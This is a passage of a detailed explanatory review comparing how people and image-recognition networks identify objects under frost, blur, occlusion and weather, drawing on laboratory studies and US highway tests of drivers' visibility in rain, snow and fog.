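A standard ResNet-50 had an area of 0.429 on frost, an HMRI of 0.521 and a superiority index of 0.011. The paper's table does not list the human area, but these three numbers determine it. The part of the network's area that lies under the human curve is 0.429 × (1 − 0.011), or 0.424. By definition this is also 0.521 of the human area, which gives

human area = 0.429 × (1 − 0.011) / 0.521 ≈ 0.81

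Shen and colleagues give the same three measures for this network after further training, and for a second network before and after, and each set yields the same human accuracy of 0.81. Averaged over all severities, people named the object behind the frost 81% of the time and the ResNet-50 43% of the time. By its superiority index, the ResNet-50 beat people somewhere in the range of severities, but by almost nothing.

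The same calculation works for two kinds of blur in the paper's table. Median blur replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and glass blur imitates the view through frosted glass.

| Corruption | People (calculated) | Standard ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 after retraining on the corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Glass blur | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
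| Frost | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

People found the three about equally hard. The network did worst on frost, though the severity scale should have made the pictures comparable. One possible reason is that frost adds bright edges and patterns, while blur only removes detail, but the experiment does not test this.

Shen and colleagues briefly continued training the network on about 12,000 ImageNet photographs, with frost added over the same range of strengths as in their own frost images. They say five passes through such a set are usually enough to show progress. The training raised the area on frost from 0.429 to 0.575, closing a little under 40% of the gap to people. The Tübingen networks that overtook people on a single distortion were trained on more than 20 times as many photographs, so the frost result is a poor guide to how much a network could improve with more training.

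Shen and colleagues also retrained a ResNet-50 that had learned from photographs repainted in the style of various artworks. The repainting makes surface texture an unreliable clue, so the network has to rely more on shape. On frost, it started at 0.423, no better than the standard network, and reached 0.517 after retraining.

None of the networks in the study matched human accuracy over the whole range of severities. Three vision transformers, including DINOv2, came closest. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and calculates how each patch relates to all the others, whereas a ResNet starts from small neighbourhoods of pixels. With Gaussian noise, in which the random changes follow a bell curve, two of these transformers and a network of a different design did better than people once severity exceeded 0.85. These three networks could evidently use traces of the object that people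 could no longer make out in a fifth of a second.

A different severity scale would change all the areas under the curves by stretching some parts of the curves and compressing others. VIF includes a model of human vision, so its steps reflect what a person would lose rather than what a network would. This makes the size of the human advantage harder to state. It does not affect how people and networks rank at a given severity, because both were tested on equally damaged images.

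### What "largely unimpaired" can mean

The online study makes the Tübingen group's phrase about raindrops and snowflakes more precise, at least for computer-made corruptions. Shen and colleagues found that human accuracy fell slowly up to a turning point and much faster after it, for every corruption they plotted. For noise, that point was a severity of about 0.8.

An invented curve shows how this fits the frost figure. Suppose people get 90% right at every severity up to 0.8, and their accuracy then falls in a straight line to 6.25%, the level of guessing, at a severity of 1. The area under this curve is

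0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × (0.90 + 0.0625)/2 ≈ 0.82

which is almost the measured value. If the real frost curve is similar, people would hardly notice the difference between no frost and the coating with a severity of 0.71, but would get fewer than a third right at 0.96.

On this reading, "largely unimpaired" holds only within a wide range of conditions. People average 81% because they miss few objects across most of that range and most objects in the heaviest frost, rather than a fifth at every level. An experiment with only moderate frost would therefore make human vision look almost perfect, and a slightly heavier coating could change the result completely.

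### Video clips with sound

Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing people on rain and snow in *AVROBUSTBENCH*, a benchmark of video clips in which picture and sound deteriorate together, as they do in a storm. It has 15 types of corruption, each at five severities. Five of the types resemble weather, and a sixth in the same group imitates the view under water. A smoke effect adds a grey haze along with sirens and alarms, but there is no fog.

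The table describes the five weather effects. The last column gives CAV-MAE's accuracy at the highest severity. CAV-MAE is a network that combines the soundtrack with a single frame of the video, and it got 65.5% of clean clips right.

| Effect | Change to the picture | Added sound | CAV-MAE, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | ImageNet-C's snow | soft, airy snowfall | 25% |
| Rain | smeared, bluish drops | heavy rain | 30% |
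| Frost | ImageNet-C's frost | rough and gritty | 47% |
| Spatter | ImageNet-C's drops and mud | dripping taps | 48% |
| Wind | ImageNet-C's motion blur | strong gusts | 50% |

For the human test, Maharana and colleagues recruited 30 volunteers and picked 30 difficult clips by hand, all at the highest severity. The volunteers chose the action in each clip from 20 plausible labels and took 20 to 30 seconds on average. They got about 89% right, compared with the 5% expected from guessing.

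This is a strong result for clips at the highest severity, but the paper reports only an overall average across all 15 corruptions, with no separate score for rain or snow. If the clips were spread evenly across the corruptions, two showed snow and two showed rain. The volunteers found clips with noise and other digital damage somewhat harder than the rest, so there is no sign that weather was the main difficulty.

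The 89% reflects hearing as well as sight, because the volunteers said that they relied on the picture or the sound, depending on the clip. The added noise was as powerful as the original soundtrack, but a barking dog or a trumpet can still be audible at that level. CAV-MAE's results suggest that sound matters a great deal in this collection, since its accuracy fell by 9 percentage points when only the picture was damaged and by 15 when only the sound was damaged.

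The volunteers' score also can't be compared with CAV-MAE's average of 36% at the same severity. The network had to choose among 309 labels and was tested on more than 14,000 clips instead of 30. The volunteers had half a minute and a moving picture, while the network had one frame. Still, a moving picture is closer to everyday life than a photograph shown for 200 milliseconds, and it helps especially with snow, because the flakes move.

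### The missing test in rain and falling snow

A limited search of research preprints found no laboratory study with a separate human score for recognising objects in rain or falling snow, real or simulated. Such a study may exist in medical or psychological journals, which the search did not cover. The closest studies, by Geirhos and colleagues and by Dodge and Karam, tested people on noise, blur and similar distortions.

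Noise and blur cannot simply stand in for weather. Shen and colleagues checked which corruptions affect people so similarly that measuring one could replace measuring another. Four kinds of noise formed one group and five kinds of blur another. Frost belonged to neither, and its human performance curve differed from those of all the other corruptions. Frost may likewise not predict how people cope with snow, which covers an object in separate patches, or with rain, which mostly adds bright streaks.

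The experiment would not be difficult to run, because the code for ImageNet-C's snow and for a simple kind of rain is public, as is the software that Shen and colleagues used for their comparison. Their severity scale might need adjusting, since VIF works best for damage that weakens the image locally or adds noise, and a large flake does neither where it completely covers the object. Simulated snow would also leave out much of what real snow does to a scene. But the experiment would measure how well people recognize objects in the same pictures that networks have been failing on since 2019.

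## Objects partly hidden: how people fill in what an obstacle covers

Falling snow covers an object in many small patches. Psychologists have long studied how people recognize objects hidden in this way, though usually with bars, blots or ovals in still pictures. Their results apply less well to rain, whose streaks hide very little of the background but can still break up an outline.

In 1981 the psychologist Albert Bregman published a picture of scattered letter fragments that is hard to read. In another version, an ink blot fills the gaps between the same fragments, and most people see at once that they are parts of several Bs. The blot lets viewers tell where a stroke ends and where something covers it, even though it gives no information about the hidden strokes.

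This demonstration relies on how the picture looks to the viewer, and timed tests have given conflicting results. Johnson and Olshausen (2005) review the earlier work in *The recognition of partially visible natural objects in the presence and absence of their occluders*. Brown and Koch found that people were generally slower to identify letter fragments when the occluder was visible, but Gerbino and Salmaso found that people matched simple shapes faster and more accurately when it was visible.

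### Photographs with visible and missing occluders

Johnson and Olshausen tested the effect on photographs of everyday objects. Forty volunteers read a word, such as "pumpkin", and then decided whether the next picture matched it. Each picture contained plain coloured ovals and an object with 15% to 75% of its area missing. In the "occluded" version the ovals lay over the missing parts. In the "deleted" version the same parts were missing, but the ovals lay behind the object, so nothing in the picture accounted for the gaps. A mask followed 40 to 400 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

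People recognised 78.2% of the partly occluded objects and 74.5% of the partly deleted ones. The two rates did not differ when 15% of the object was missing, and the advantage for occluded objects was greatest when 60% or 75% was missing. This advantage was at least as large when the mask came after 40 milliseconds as when it came after 400.

These percentages count only the trials in which the picture matched the word, so the occluded pictures would also score higher if the ovals made people readier to answer "yes". Another experiment left out the word and asked 12 people whether they could name the object. With 60% missing, they said yes to 92.0% of the occluded pictures and 80.0% of the deleted ones, but these figures rely on self-report.

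A surprise memory test is more convincing. Twelve other volunteers first judged only whether the ovals were in front of each object or behind it. They then saw complete, tilted objects without ovals and said which ones they remembered. They recognised 48% to 51% of the objects they had seen behind ovals, and 39% to 44% of those with deleted parts. The test pictures looked the same in both cases, so a bias towards answering "yes" can't explain the difference.

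### Amodal completion and relatable edges

Scientific American's *Reading between the Lines* gives the example of a dog behind a picket fence. People see one dog rather than several slices. Psychologists call this amodal completion, which means perceiving an object as continuing behind whatever hides it. It is called "amodal" because the viewer doesn't see any colour or outline in the hidden part.

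The visual system has to work out which fragments belong together. Kellman and Shipley proposed a rule for this in 1991, which Tse summarises in *Complete mergeability and amodal completion* (1999). Two visible edges are "relatable" if straight lines extending them behind the occluder would meet at a right or obtuse angle, and people see relatable edges as one continuous edge.

Suppose a snowflake hides 10 centimetres of a car's curved roofline. On the left the edge disappears behind the flake rising at 30°, and on the right it comes out at the same height, falling at 30°. The extended lines meet halfway across, 5 × tan 30° = 2.9 centimetres above the two ends. The angle between them is

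180° − 30° − 30° = 120°

so the edges are relatable and the viewer should see a single roof. If the slopes were 50° each, the angle would be 80°, and the rule would predict two unconnected edges.

Tse objected that relatability is neither necessary nor sufficient for completion. Relatability is also a rule about edges, so it can restore an outline but not a hidden detail, such as a number plate. People may recognise many objects from the visible parts without completing them. Johnson and Olshausen point out that a system that only matched visible fragments to remembered objects would do no better when the occluder was visible, so their results suggest that such matching is not the whole explanation.

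If people recognise a partly hidden object more easily when they see the obstacle as separate from it, an obstacle that blends into the scene should make recognition harder. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, tested this by drawing lines across photographs. Their 165 participants saw an object for 150 milliseconds, with or without lines over it, then a mask, then an uncovered object, and said whether the two objects were the same kind of thing. They were right 93.0% of the time without lines, 87.4% with black lines and 85.5% with lines in a colour from the surrounding scene, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

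Matching colours did only slightly more harm, and the difference was only just statistically significant. White flakes in front of a snowy field may have a similar effect. The older convolutional networks in the study, such as ResNet and VGG, showed the opposite pattern and did worst with black lines. Most of the transformers slightly resembled people. The networks had to choose among 1,000 labels, so their accuracy can't be compared directly with the human scores.

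### Recognition from a tenth of an object

Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, reduced the visible part of an object much further. They used 325 objects from five categories (animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles) and showed random parts of each, as if through small round holes. Twenty-one people saw each picture for 25 to 150 milliseconds and chose its category. They were right 80% of the time with about 35% of the object visible and 59% of the time with about 10% visible, compared with 20% for guessing.

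Those figures are for pictures followed by a blank grey screen. When a noise mask followed within 100 milliseconds, accuracy on partial objects fell sharply. The mask reduced accuracy on whole objects only at the shortest exposures. Tang and colleagues took this as a sign that partial objects need extra recurrent processing, which the mask interrupts.

Brain recordings from an earlier study support this. Patients with epilepsy who had implanted electrodes viewed similar pictures, and their brains responded to partial objects about 50 milliseconds later than to whole ones. The delay varied from picture to picture. At one electrode, the response peaked at 206 milliseconds for one partial view of an object and at 248 milliseconds for another. In a separate group of 33 people, the mask impaired recognition of the second view more.

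Across all the pictures in the categories that two selected electrodes responded to most, the correlation between delay and masking effect was 0.37, which accounts for only about 14% of the variation. The correlation is weak partly because the measurements are noisy. Each delay comes from a single trial, and different people took part in the two experiments.

Tang and colleagues then gave the same pictures to AlexNet and other feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output. The final classifier had learned the five categories only from whole objects. These networks did worse than people at every visibility level below 40%.

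To add recurrence, the researchers connected the units in one of AlexNet's last layers to one another as a Hopfield network, which stores patterns and can restore a damaged one. A tiny example shows how. Suppose the stored pattern is +1, −1, +1, −1, and occlusion flips the last value to +1. In the simplest version, the weight between two units is +1 if their stored signs match and −1 if they differ. The fourth unit then receives

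(−1)(+1) + (+1)(−1) + (−1)(+1) = −3

and switches back to −1, while the other three keep their signs. In the real network the stored patterns were AlexNet's responses to whole objects, and each partial object's pattern moved step by step towards one of them.

This network got 57% of the partial objects right, which was clearly better than AlexNet and closer to human accuracy. It also showed a masking effect, with 37% accuracy when the mask replaced the picture after two steps and 58% after 256 steps.

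The volunteers had spent their lives seeing animals and chairs behind other things, while the networks had not trained on anything similar for this task. Tang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with invented shapes, and people still sorted them well from small parts. This shows that people don't need experience of the particular object, although the volunteers still had plenty of practice with occlusion in general.

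### Real objects as occluders

Networks recognize a partly hidden object more easily when a plain surface covers it than when another object does. For *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) pasted two to four objects, such as animals or furniture, over each of 500 vehicles. These objects hid 60% to 80% of the vehicle in 77% of the pictures. The networks were trained on unobstructed vehicles and chose among five vehicle types.

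| Observer | Correct, whole vehicles | Correct, heavily hidden vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| People | not measured | 93.3% |
| AlexNet | 89.8% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 54.0% |
| VGG16 | 94.7% | 62.6% |
| AlexNet with Hopfield network | 77.7% | 46.0% |
| Two-stage parts model | 92.9% | 67.0% |

The human accuracy figure is flattering because the 25 participants had unlimited time to type the name of whatever was inside a red box, and Zhu and colleagues left out 5,359 answers that didn't fit exactly one of the five types. If all of those count as errors, human accuracy falls to about 73%, which is still higher than any network's. That is a lower limit, because some of the excluded answers were probably vague rather than wrong. The participants also didn't know that there were only five possible answers.

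The Hopfield network raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% on objects behind plain masks, in line with the earlier result, but brought no gain when real objects were in the way. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a real object hides the target and also triggers misleading responses in the network, as when a cat's fur activates units that respond to fur. Their own two-stage model detects parts, such as tail lights and number plates, and then checks whether their positions fit a vehicle. It did better than the other networks but still much worse than people.

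Snowflakes lie between these cases. They have little texture, but there are many of them, and their edges can look like detail on the object.

### Recurrence or more layers

Recurrence looked less special in later experiments, where researchers trained networks on partly hidden objects. In *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) compared 23 networks on small pictures of two overlapping items, such as a bag in front of a pullover. The front item hid between 50% and 75% of the one behind it.

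Recurrent networks were more accurate than feedforward ones with the same number of layers, but a feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers did nearly as well as the best recurrent one. The best predictor of accuracy was the number of successive processing steps, which is the number of layers plus, in a recurrent network, the number of repetitions. The gain levelled off beyond about eight steps.

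Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, compared 15 networks with 218 people, who saw each picture for 50 milliseconds. Some objects had many small blobs over them, as in snow, and others had a few large ones. Larger networks, recurrent or not, were more accurate, and the conditions that were hard for them were more like those that were hard for people. Among the recurrent networks, however, the larger ones made mix-ups that were less like people's.

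Kang and colleagues found that recurrent networks recognised the item at the back better if they had to name the one in front first. Identifying the occluder lets a network attribute the odd shapes to it rather than to the hidden object. The researchers call this explaining away, and they found that recurrent networks do it naturally. To test this, they replaced a network's internal state halfway through with the state produced by a different front item. Recognition of the back item got worse, while recognition of the front one hardly changed. A feedforward network also did better if it named the front item at an earlier layer.

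They then looked for the same effect in people. Participants saw a single object, then a picture of one object partly covering another, and had to name the one behind. Participants were right 76.5% of the time when the first object they saw was the one in front in the picture, and 72.5% when it was a random object. This fits explaining away, which would also account for Bregman's letters. However, a random object gives participants a third object to distinguish from the other two, which may explain part of the difference. Only 41 of the 182 participants passed the quality checks.

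Explaining away could work well in a snowstorm, because the viewer has already seen thousands of flakes, but none of these studies tested it with snow.

Models that combine vision and language have a separate weakness in reasoning about what is hidden. A model can name a half-hidden truck correctly even if it miscounts the tyres. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 of these models on 4,588 questions, such as whether a bottle was partly hidden or how many tyres a truck had. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored well below the average of three volunteers, and many models were close to chance on whether an object was hidden at all. *CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on counting objects in a regular pattern that continued behind an occluder. All four counted poorly even when the whole pattern was visible, and did worse when part of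 it was hidden. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies.

### Several views of a moving scene

All these experiments used still pictures, but falling snow keeps uncovering different parts of an object. If flakes cover 30% of an object at any moment and each view is independent of the others, the chance that a given patch is hidden in all n views is

0.3ⁿ

If each view independently hides 30% of the object, only 2.7% has never been visible after three views. Real views aren't fully independent, so the last column of the table uses a 60% chance, instead of 30%, that a patch hidden in one view is also hidden in the next.

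| Number of views | Never visible, independent views | Never visible, linked views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 10.8% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 0.3% |

For someone standing still, a single flake causes little of this linkage. A flake 5 millimetres across that falls at half a metre per second moves its own width in 10 milliseconds. But flakes come in gusts and clusters, so moments of heavy cover tend to follow one another. In a moving car, the flakes straight ahead come almost directly at the viewer, so they stay in nearly the same part of the view, often in front of the road. Waiting doesn't help with drops on the windscreen or snow lying on the object.

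Even if every patch has been visible at some point, the viewer still has to put the views together. A simple program for a fixed camera could take five frames and keep the middle brightness value at each pixel. This fails wherever a flake covers the pixel in at least three of the five frames. With 30% cover and independent frames, that happens at

10(0.3)³(0.7)² + 5(0.3)⁴(0.7) + (0.3)⁵ ≈ 16%

of pixels. Five frames therefore contain almost the whole object, but this method recovers only 84% of it. A better method would have to recognise which values came from flakes, and also follow an object that moves.

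People keep track of hidden objects over time. When an object passes behind a screen and comes out on the other side, they usually perceive a single object that was there throughout, which psychologists call the tunnel effect. Tang and colleagues list movement among the cues that could help people recognize partly visible objects, but their experiments didn't include it.

One experiment shows that a test of how well networks combine pictures can easily measure something else. In a 2018 conference paper, *Classification of Severely Occluded Image Sequences via Convolutional Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues gave a recurrent network sequences of pictures with black rectangles over them. Each picture showed a different object, sometimes in a predictable order, such as an aeroplane, a car, a bird, a cat and a deer. The table gives the share of small colour photographs that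 people and networks identified correctly.

| Observer | Predictable order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Network that sees one picture at a time | 55.0% | 53.9% |
| Recurrent network | 90.4% | 50.6% |
| Undergraduates with a brief explanation | 71.1% | 50.2% |
| Trained graduate students | 97.8% | 71.7% |

The recurrent network's advantage disappeared when the objects appeared in random order. It had learned which object comes next, and the task gave it no opportunity to combine several partial views of one object. Zheng and colleagues write that their networks outperformed all the human subjects on random sequences. This is true for handwritten digits and letters, where the recurrent network got about 88% right and the trained students 79% to 81%, but the trained students did much better than the networks on photographs. A fair test of combining views would show the same object in moving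 snow, once as a film and once as a single frame.

### Recurrence and the human lead at a glance

Movement can't explain the human lead in the Tübingen experiments, where people saw a still photograph for 200 milliseconds before a mask. The mask was there to cut recurrent processing short, but the observers still had time for some of it. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, the mask impaired recognition when it came within 100 milliseconds. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*, a review, cites magnetic brain stimulation studies in which feedback was involved within as little as 100 milliseconds. The Tübingen results neither confirm nor exclude recurrence as the cause of the human lead.

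The visible-occluder effect is harder to reconcile with recurrence, because it was just as large when the mask came after 40 milliseconds. If recurrence produced the effect and the mask stopped the recurrence, the effect should have shrunk. One forward pass may be enough to tell an occluder from a gap, or the mask may leave some early feedback intact. Johnson and Olshausen found that brain signals for the two kinds of picture first differed about 130 milliseconds after the picture appeared, which is late enough for either explanation.

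Recordings of the brain's magnetic field provide better evidence for recurrence. In *Beyond core object recognition*, a mask lowered people's accuracy only when objects were partly hidden. It also made those objects harder to identify from the brain signals between 185 and 237 milliseconds. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* cites evidence that recurrence also contributes when objects are in plain view.

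Recurrence is probably part of how people recognise hidden objects, since it lets the brain reuse the same neurons for several steps. A lack of recurrence is less likely to explain why the networks failed, because extra layers can do much the same job, and the 152-layer network in the Tübingen study still failed on noise.

Training seems to matter more. The deep feedforward networks that kept up with recurrent ones had learned from partly hidden objects, unlike those that fell far behind people. The type of occluder in training matters too. Coggan and Tong (2024), in *Naturalistic dataset augmentation and self-supervised learning lead to more human-like recognition*, trained networks on photographs partly covered by either plain computer-drawn shapes or real objects. Both kinds of training raised accuracy on a test with nine types of occluder, including mud splashes and bars. Only the real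 objects made the networks more like people on both measures, which compared errors on individual images and accuracy across the types of occluder. Adults have seen partly hidden objects all their lives, so experiments on them alone can't separate the effect of that experience from that of how the brain is built.

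## Drivers in real rain, snow and fog: what people can and cannot see

In the laboratory experiments, observers knew an object was in front of them and only had to name it. Drivers also have to notice the object in time to stop, and judge how far away it is and how fast they are approaching it. Someone can be good at naming objects in the rain but bad at noticing them or judging speed. The claim that rain and snow leave human recognition "largely unimpaired" therefore needs to be tested separately for each ability.

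### Noticing and naming objects at night

The Federal Highway Administration's *Enhanced Night Visibility Series* (2005) reports detailed measurements from headlamp tests on a closed road in Virginia. For the rain test, towers above the road produced about 10 centimetres of rain an hour, and most drivers needed their wipers at high speed. Ten drivers were aged 18 to 25, ten were 40 to 50 and ten were over 65. They drove at 16 kilometres an hour with the street lighting off. They pressed a button when they could tell that something was on the road, then pressed it again and named the object aloud when they could tell what it was.

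With ordinary halogen low-beam headlamps, drivers noticed objects from an average of 60 metres away in rain, compared with 184 metres in clear weather. *Enhanced Night Visibility Series, Volume III* describes the clear-weather test, which used nine types of object. The rain test used only seven, so the averages are not strictly comparable. But the two extra types could explain the whole difference only if drivers had noticed them from more than 600 metres away on low beam.

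Drivers had much less trouble naming the objects. They recognised them from an average of 54 metres, only about 7 metres after noticing them. At 16 kilometres an hour, that distance takes 1.5 seconds to cover, and this includes some time spent pressing the button. The drivers had seen pictures of all seven objects beforehand, which made naming them easier than it would be on an ordinary road.

Much of the information that drivers lose in rain seems to disappear before it reaches the car, so the shorter distances are not necessarily the fault of their eyes. Headlamp light crosses the rain on its way to the pedestrian and again on its way back, and the drops scatter some of it straight back at the driver. One of the cars had a heat-sensing camera with a display for the driver. With it, drivers noticed objects from 209 metres in clear weather but from only 54 metres in rain, a larger loss than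 with headlamps alone.

### Enough distance to stop

A driver needs to notice an object from further away than the car takes to stop. The Federal Highway Administration calculated the stopping distance as

stopping distance = 2.5v + v²/(2gf)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and f is the friction between tyres and road, which the researchers set at 0.35 for a wet surface. The first term is the distance the car covers in 2.5 seconds, which is enough time for about 95% of drivers to react to something unexpected. The second is the braking distance.

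The table applies this equation to the distances measured with halogen low beams in the rain. The last column shows the highest speed at which a driver who noticed the object at the average distance could still stop in time.

| Object | Noticed from | Highest speed that allows a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in black | 39 m | 36 km/h |
| Strip of lorry tyre | 42 m | 38 km/h |
| Child's bicycle, lying on its side | 65 m | 51 km/h |
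| Cyclist in white | 78 m | 58 km/h |
| Pedestrian in white, crossing the road | 81 m | 59 km/h |

These speeds are probably too high. The drivers expected to find objects on the road, had no other traffic to watch and were moving very slowly. The halogen lamps also pointed higher and further to the left than usual, which probably increased the distances. On a real road in similar rain, a driver at 50 kilometres an hour would often see a pedestrian in dark clothes too late.

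Drivers may not realise how little they can see. They noticed objects from about 55 metres with high-intensity discharge lamps and from 60 metres with halogen lamps, which are less bright. Yet they rated the brighter lamps slightly higher. That difference was small enough to be chance, but the drivers did not prefer the lamps that let them see further.

### Snow, fog and the age of the driver

The same research programme repeated the test in artificial snow with 20 drivers, none over 50, and in artificial fog with 30. The snow test used only pedestrians, and the fog test used only a pedestrian in white crossing the road. All distances in the table are for halogen low beams.

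| Weather | Pedestrian in white, crossing: noticed from | Pedestrian in black, crossing: noticed from | All objects: noticed from | All objects: recognised from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 81 m | 39 m | 60 m | 54 m |
| Snow | 71 m | 40 m | 59 m | 55 m |
| Fog | 51 m | not tested | 51 m | 48 m |

The order from rain to fog depends on how heavy the researchers made each type of weather, so it doesn't show that fog is always worse. Clothing mattered about as much as the weather did. White clothing reflects the headlamps at night, and even in falling snow, drivers noticed a pedestrian in white from almost twice as far away as one in black.

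In rain, snow and fog, drivers recognised an object within a few metres of noticing it. The evidence is weaker for snow and fog, because a driver who had seen only pedestrians could guess that the next dim shape was one too.

Although drivers over 65 had poorer eyesight on standard tests, they noticed objects in the rain from about the same distance as the youngest group. In fog, the two older groups noticed the pedestrian from about 8 metres further away than the youngest group did. Only the youngest drivers missed the pedestrian altogether, and they did so six times.

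The researchers suggested that young drivers had less experience of looking for hazards in fog. If so, practice helps people see in bad weather, at least when they are searching for something. But each age group had only ten people, and the researchers thought the difference might be an accident of the experiment. Older drivers may also be more cautious and press the button at a fainter sign of a hazard.

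All these results are for night driving. Similar weather probably affects drivers less by day, when they don't depend on their headlamps. TRL's *Some aspects of motorway traffic behaviour in fog* (1980) treats daytime and night-time fog as separate conditions.

### The dispute over speed in fog

Drivers also have to judge their speed. They look at the speedometer only now and then, and otherwise rely on how quickly the road seems to move past. Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998), in *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops*, proposed that fog distorts this impression, so drivers think they are going far more slowly than they are. The Independent described two of their experiments. In one, people judged a landscape to be moving more slowly when it looked misty or foggy. In the other, people trying to hold a set speed in a simulator went faster as the view became foggier.

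This would explain why people drive too fast in fog, but the simulated fog was unrealistic. It lowered the contrast of everything in the scene by the same amount, whereas real fog hides distant objects far more than near ones. This simplification turned out to matter a great deal for a moving road. The low-contrast Tübingen photographs shared it, but it matters less for naming a single object in a still picture, because its parts are all at about the same distance.

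Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012), in *Foggy perception slows us down*, compared the two kinds of fog on a screen that filled almost the whole field of view. Both kinds reduced the overall contrast of the scene by the same amount. In the first experiment, 12 experienced drivers saw pairs of short scenes, one clear and one with reduced contrast, and said which was moving faster. The researchers adjusted the speed of the second scene until the two seemed equal. In another experiment, 10 other drivers tried to drive at 40, 60 or 90 kilometres an hour without a speedometer. The table gives averages over the three speeds.

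| View | Speed that looked as fast as the clear scene | Speed when trying to hold the target |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 65.0 km/h | 85.1 km/h |
| Realistic fog, moderate | 54.7 km/h | 77.3 km/h |
| Realistic fog, severe | 41.7 km/h | 70.9 km/h |
| Same contrast loss everywhere, moderate | 95.5 km/h | 93.6 km/h |
| Same contrast loss everywhere, severe | 95.2 km/h | 101.3 km/h |

In severe realistic fog, driving at about 42 kilometres an hour looked as fast as 65 did in clear weather, so drivers overestimated their speed and slowed down. When contrast was reduced equally across the whole scene, they underestimated their speed and sped up, as Snowden and colleagues had found.

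The likely reason is that different parts of the road move across the eye at very different rates. For a driver whose eyes are at height h, a point on the road at distance d ahead moves through the field of view at

angular speed = vh/(d² + h²)

At 60 kilometres an hour, with the driver's eyes 1.2 metres above the road, a point on the road 5 metres ahead appears to move at 43 degrees per second, and a point 50 metres ahead at less than half a degree per second. Real fog hides the distant part of the road, which appears to move slowly in the centre of the view, and leaves the faster-moving part near the car visible. If drivers' impression of speed comes from whatever is most visible, they will overestimate how fast they are going.

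Pretto and colleagues tested this idea with an artificial "anti-fog", which hid the road near the car and left the distance clear. Ten new drivers tried to hold 60 kilometres an hour. On average they drove at 68 with a clear view, 53 in fog and 104 in anti-fog. Fog and anti-fog reduced overall contrast by the same amount, so that reduction can't explain why people slowed down in fog and sped up in anti-fog.

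A peer reviewer of *Foggy perception slows us down* noted that the simulated road had few landmarks, no other vehicles and no bends. The researchers had kept the roadside bare so that drivers could not work out their speed by counting the objects they passed. This makes the experiment a good test of perception but a poorer guide to how people drive. The fog was also extremely thick, with visibility of 30 metres in the moderate condition and 10 in the severe one.

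Even the drivers who slowed down were going too fast. The three target speeds average 63 kilometres an hour, and the drivers exceeded them by about 22 on a clear road and about 8 in severe fog. At the resulting 71 kilometres an hour in fog, the stopping distance on a wet road is about 106 metres, more than ten times as far as they could see. However, they had been told to reach a set speed and might have chosen a much lower one themselves.

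Later research has mostly supported Pretto and colleagues' findings, according to the review of earlier work in *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm*. Snowden and colleagues' result still applies where contrast falls by the same amount everywhere. Pretto and colleagues give the example of a dirty or misted windscreen, which may therefore make a driver go faster without noticing.

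If fog makes a car seem to go faster, something else must explain why people drive too fast in it. They may just not slow down enough. TRL's researchers measured real traffic on the M4 motorway in daytime fogs with visibility down to 150 metres, and found that the average speed hardly changed until the fog was fairly thick. Even in the thickest of these fogs, drivers could see five times as far as in the simulator's moderate fog. But a car at 113 km/h (70 mph) needs about 221 metres to stop on a wet road, which is farther than drivers could see in the thickest fog.

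### Judging distance

Drivers in fog also tend to follow the car in front too closely. A common explanation is that fog makes things look further away, though *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm* treats this as less well established than the effect on speed. The explanation is plausible because people are used to distant hills looking pale, and fog makes a nearby car look pale too.

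Even a modest overestimate of distance would reduce the time a driver has to react. If a driver at 90 kilometres an hour wants to stay 50 metres behind another car but sees every distance as 20% longer than it is, the real gap will be 42 metres, and the time to react will fall from 2 seconds to 1.7.

Pedestrians face a similar problem when they judge whether they can cross before a car arrives. Sudkamp and Souto (2023) note that much less is known about how low contrast affects pedestrians than about how it affects drivers.

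### Why crash figures don't measure eyesight

In 1999, 87 vehicles collided in thick fog on a Canadian motorway. In *New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from the fog*, Culham (2012) cites this accident and rough, second-hand statistics suggesting that about a quarter of car crashes are weather-related and that fog doubles the risk of an accident.

The share of crashes also says little about risk unless we know how much driving people do in bad weather. If a quarter of all driving took place in bad weather, a quarter of crashes would mean no extra risk at all. If the figure were a tenth, the risk per kilometre would be three times as high as in good weather:

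(0.25/0.10) / (0.75/0.90) = 3

Even an accurate figure for crash risk would not measure how well people see, because rain and snow also make roads slippery, which would increase crashes even if drivers saw perfectly. Friction is roughly 0.7 on a dry road, 0.35 on a wet one and 0.2 on packed snow. At those values, a driver travelling at 90 kilometres an hour who notices a hazard equally early in each case needs 108 metres to stop on the dry road, 154 on the wet one and 222 on the snow.

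Other changes lower the risk. Some people slow down in a storm or stay at home, and those who do drive may be more experienced or have better tyres. Fog reduces grip less than rain or snow does, so its crash figures depend more on visibility. They also depend on how closely cars follow one another, since a single mistake can cause a pile-up of dozens of vehicles.

### Near objects and distant ones

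The laboratory photographs in the Tübingen experiments corresponded to fairly near objects. Each took up about 3 degrees of the field of view, as a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall does from about 32 metres away. A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour on a wet road needs 46 metres to stop, so at that distance it can no longer stop in time.

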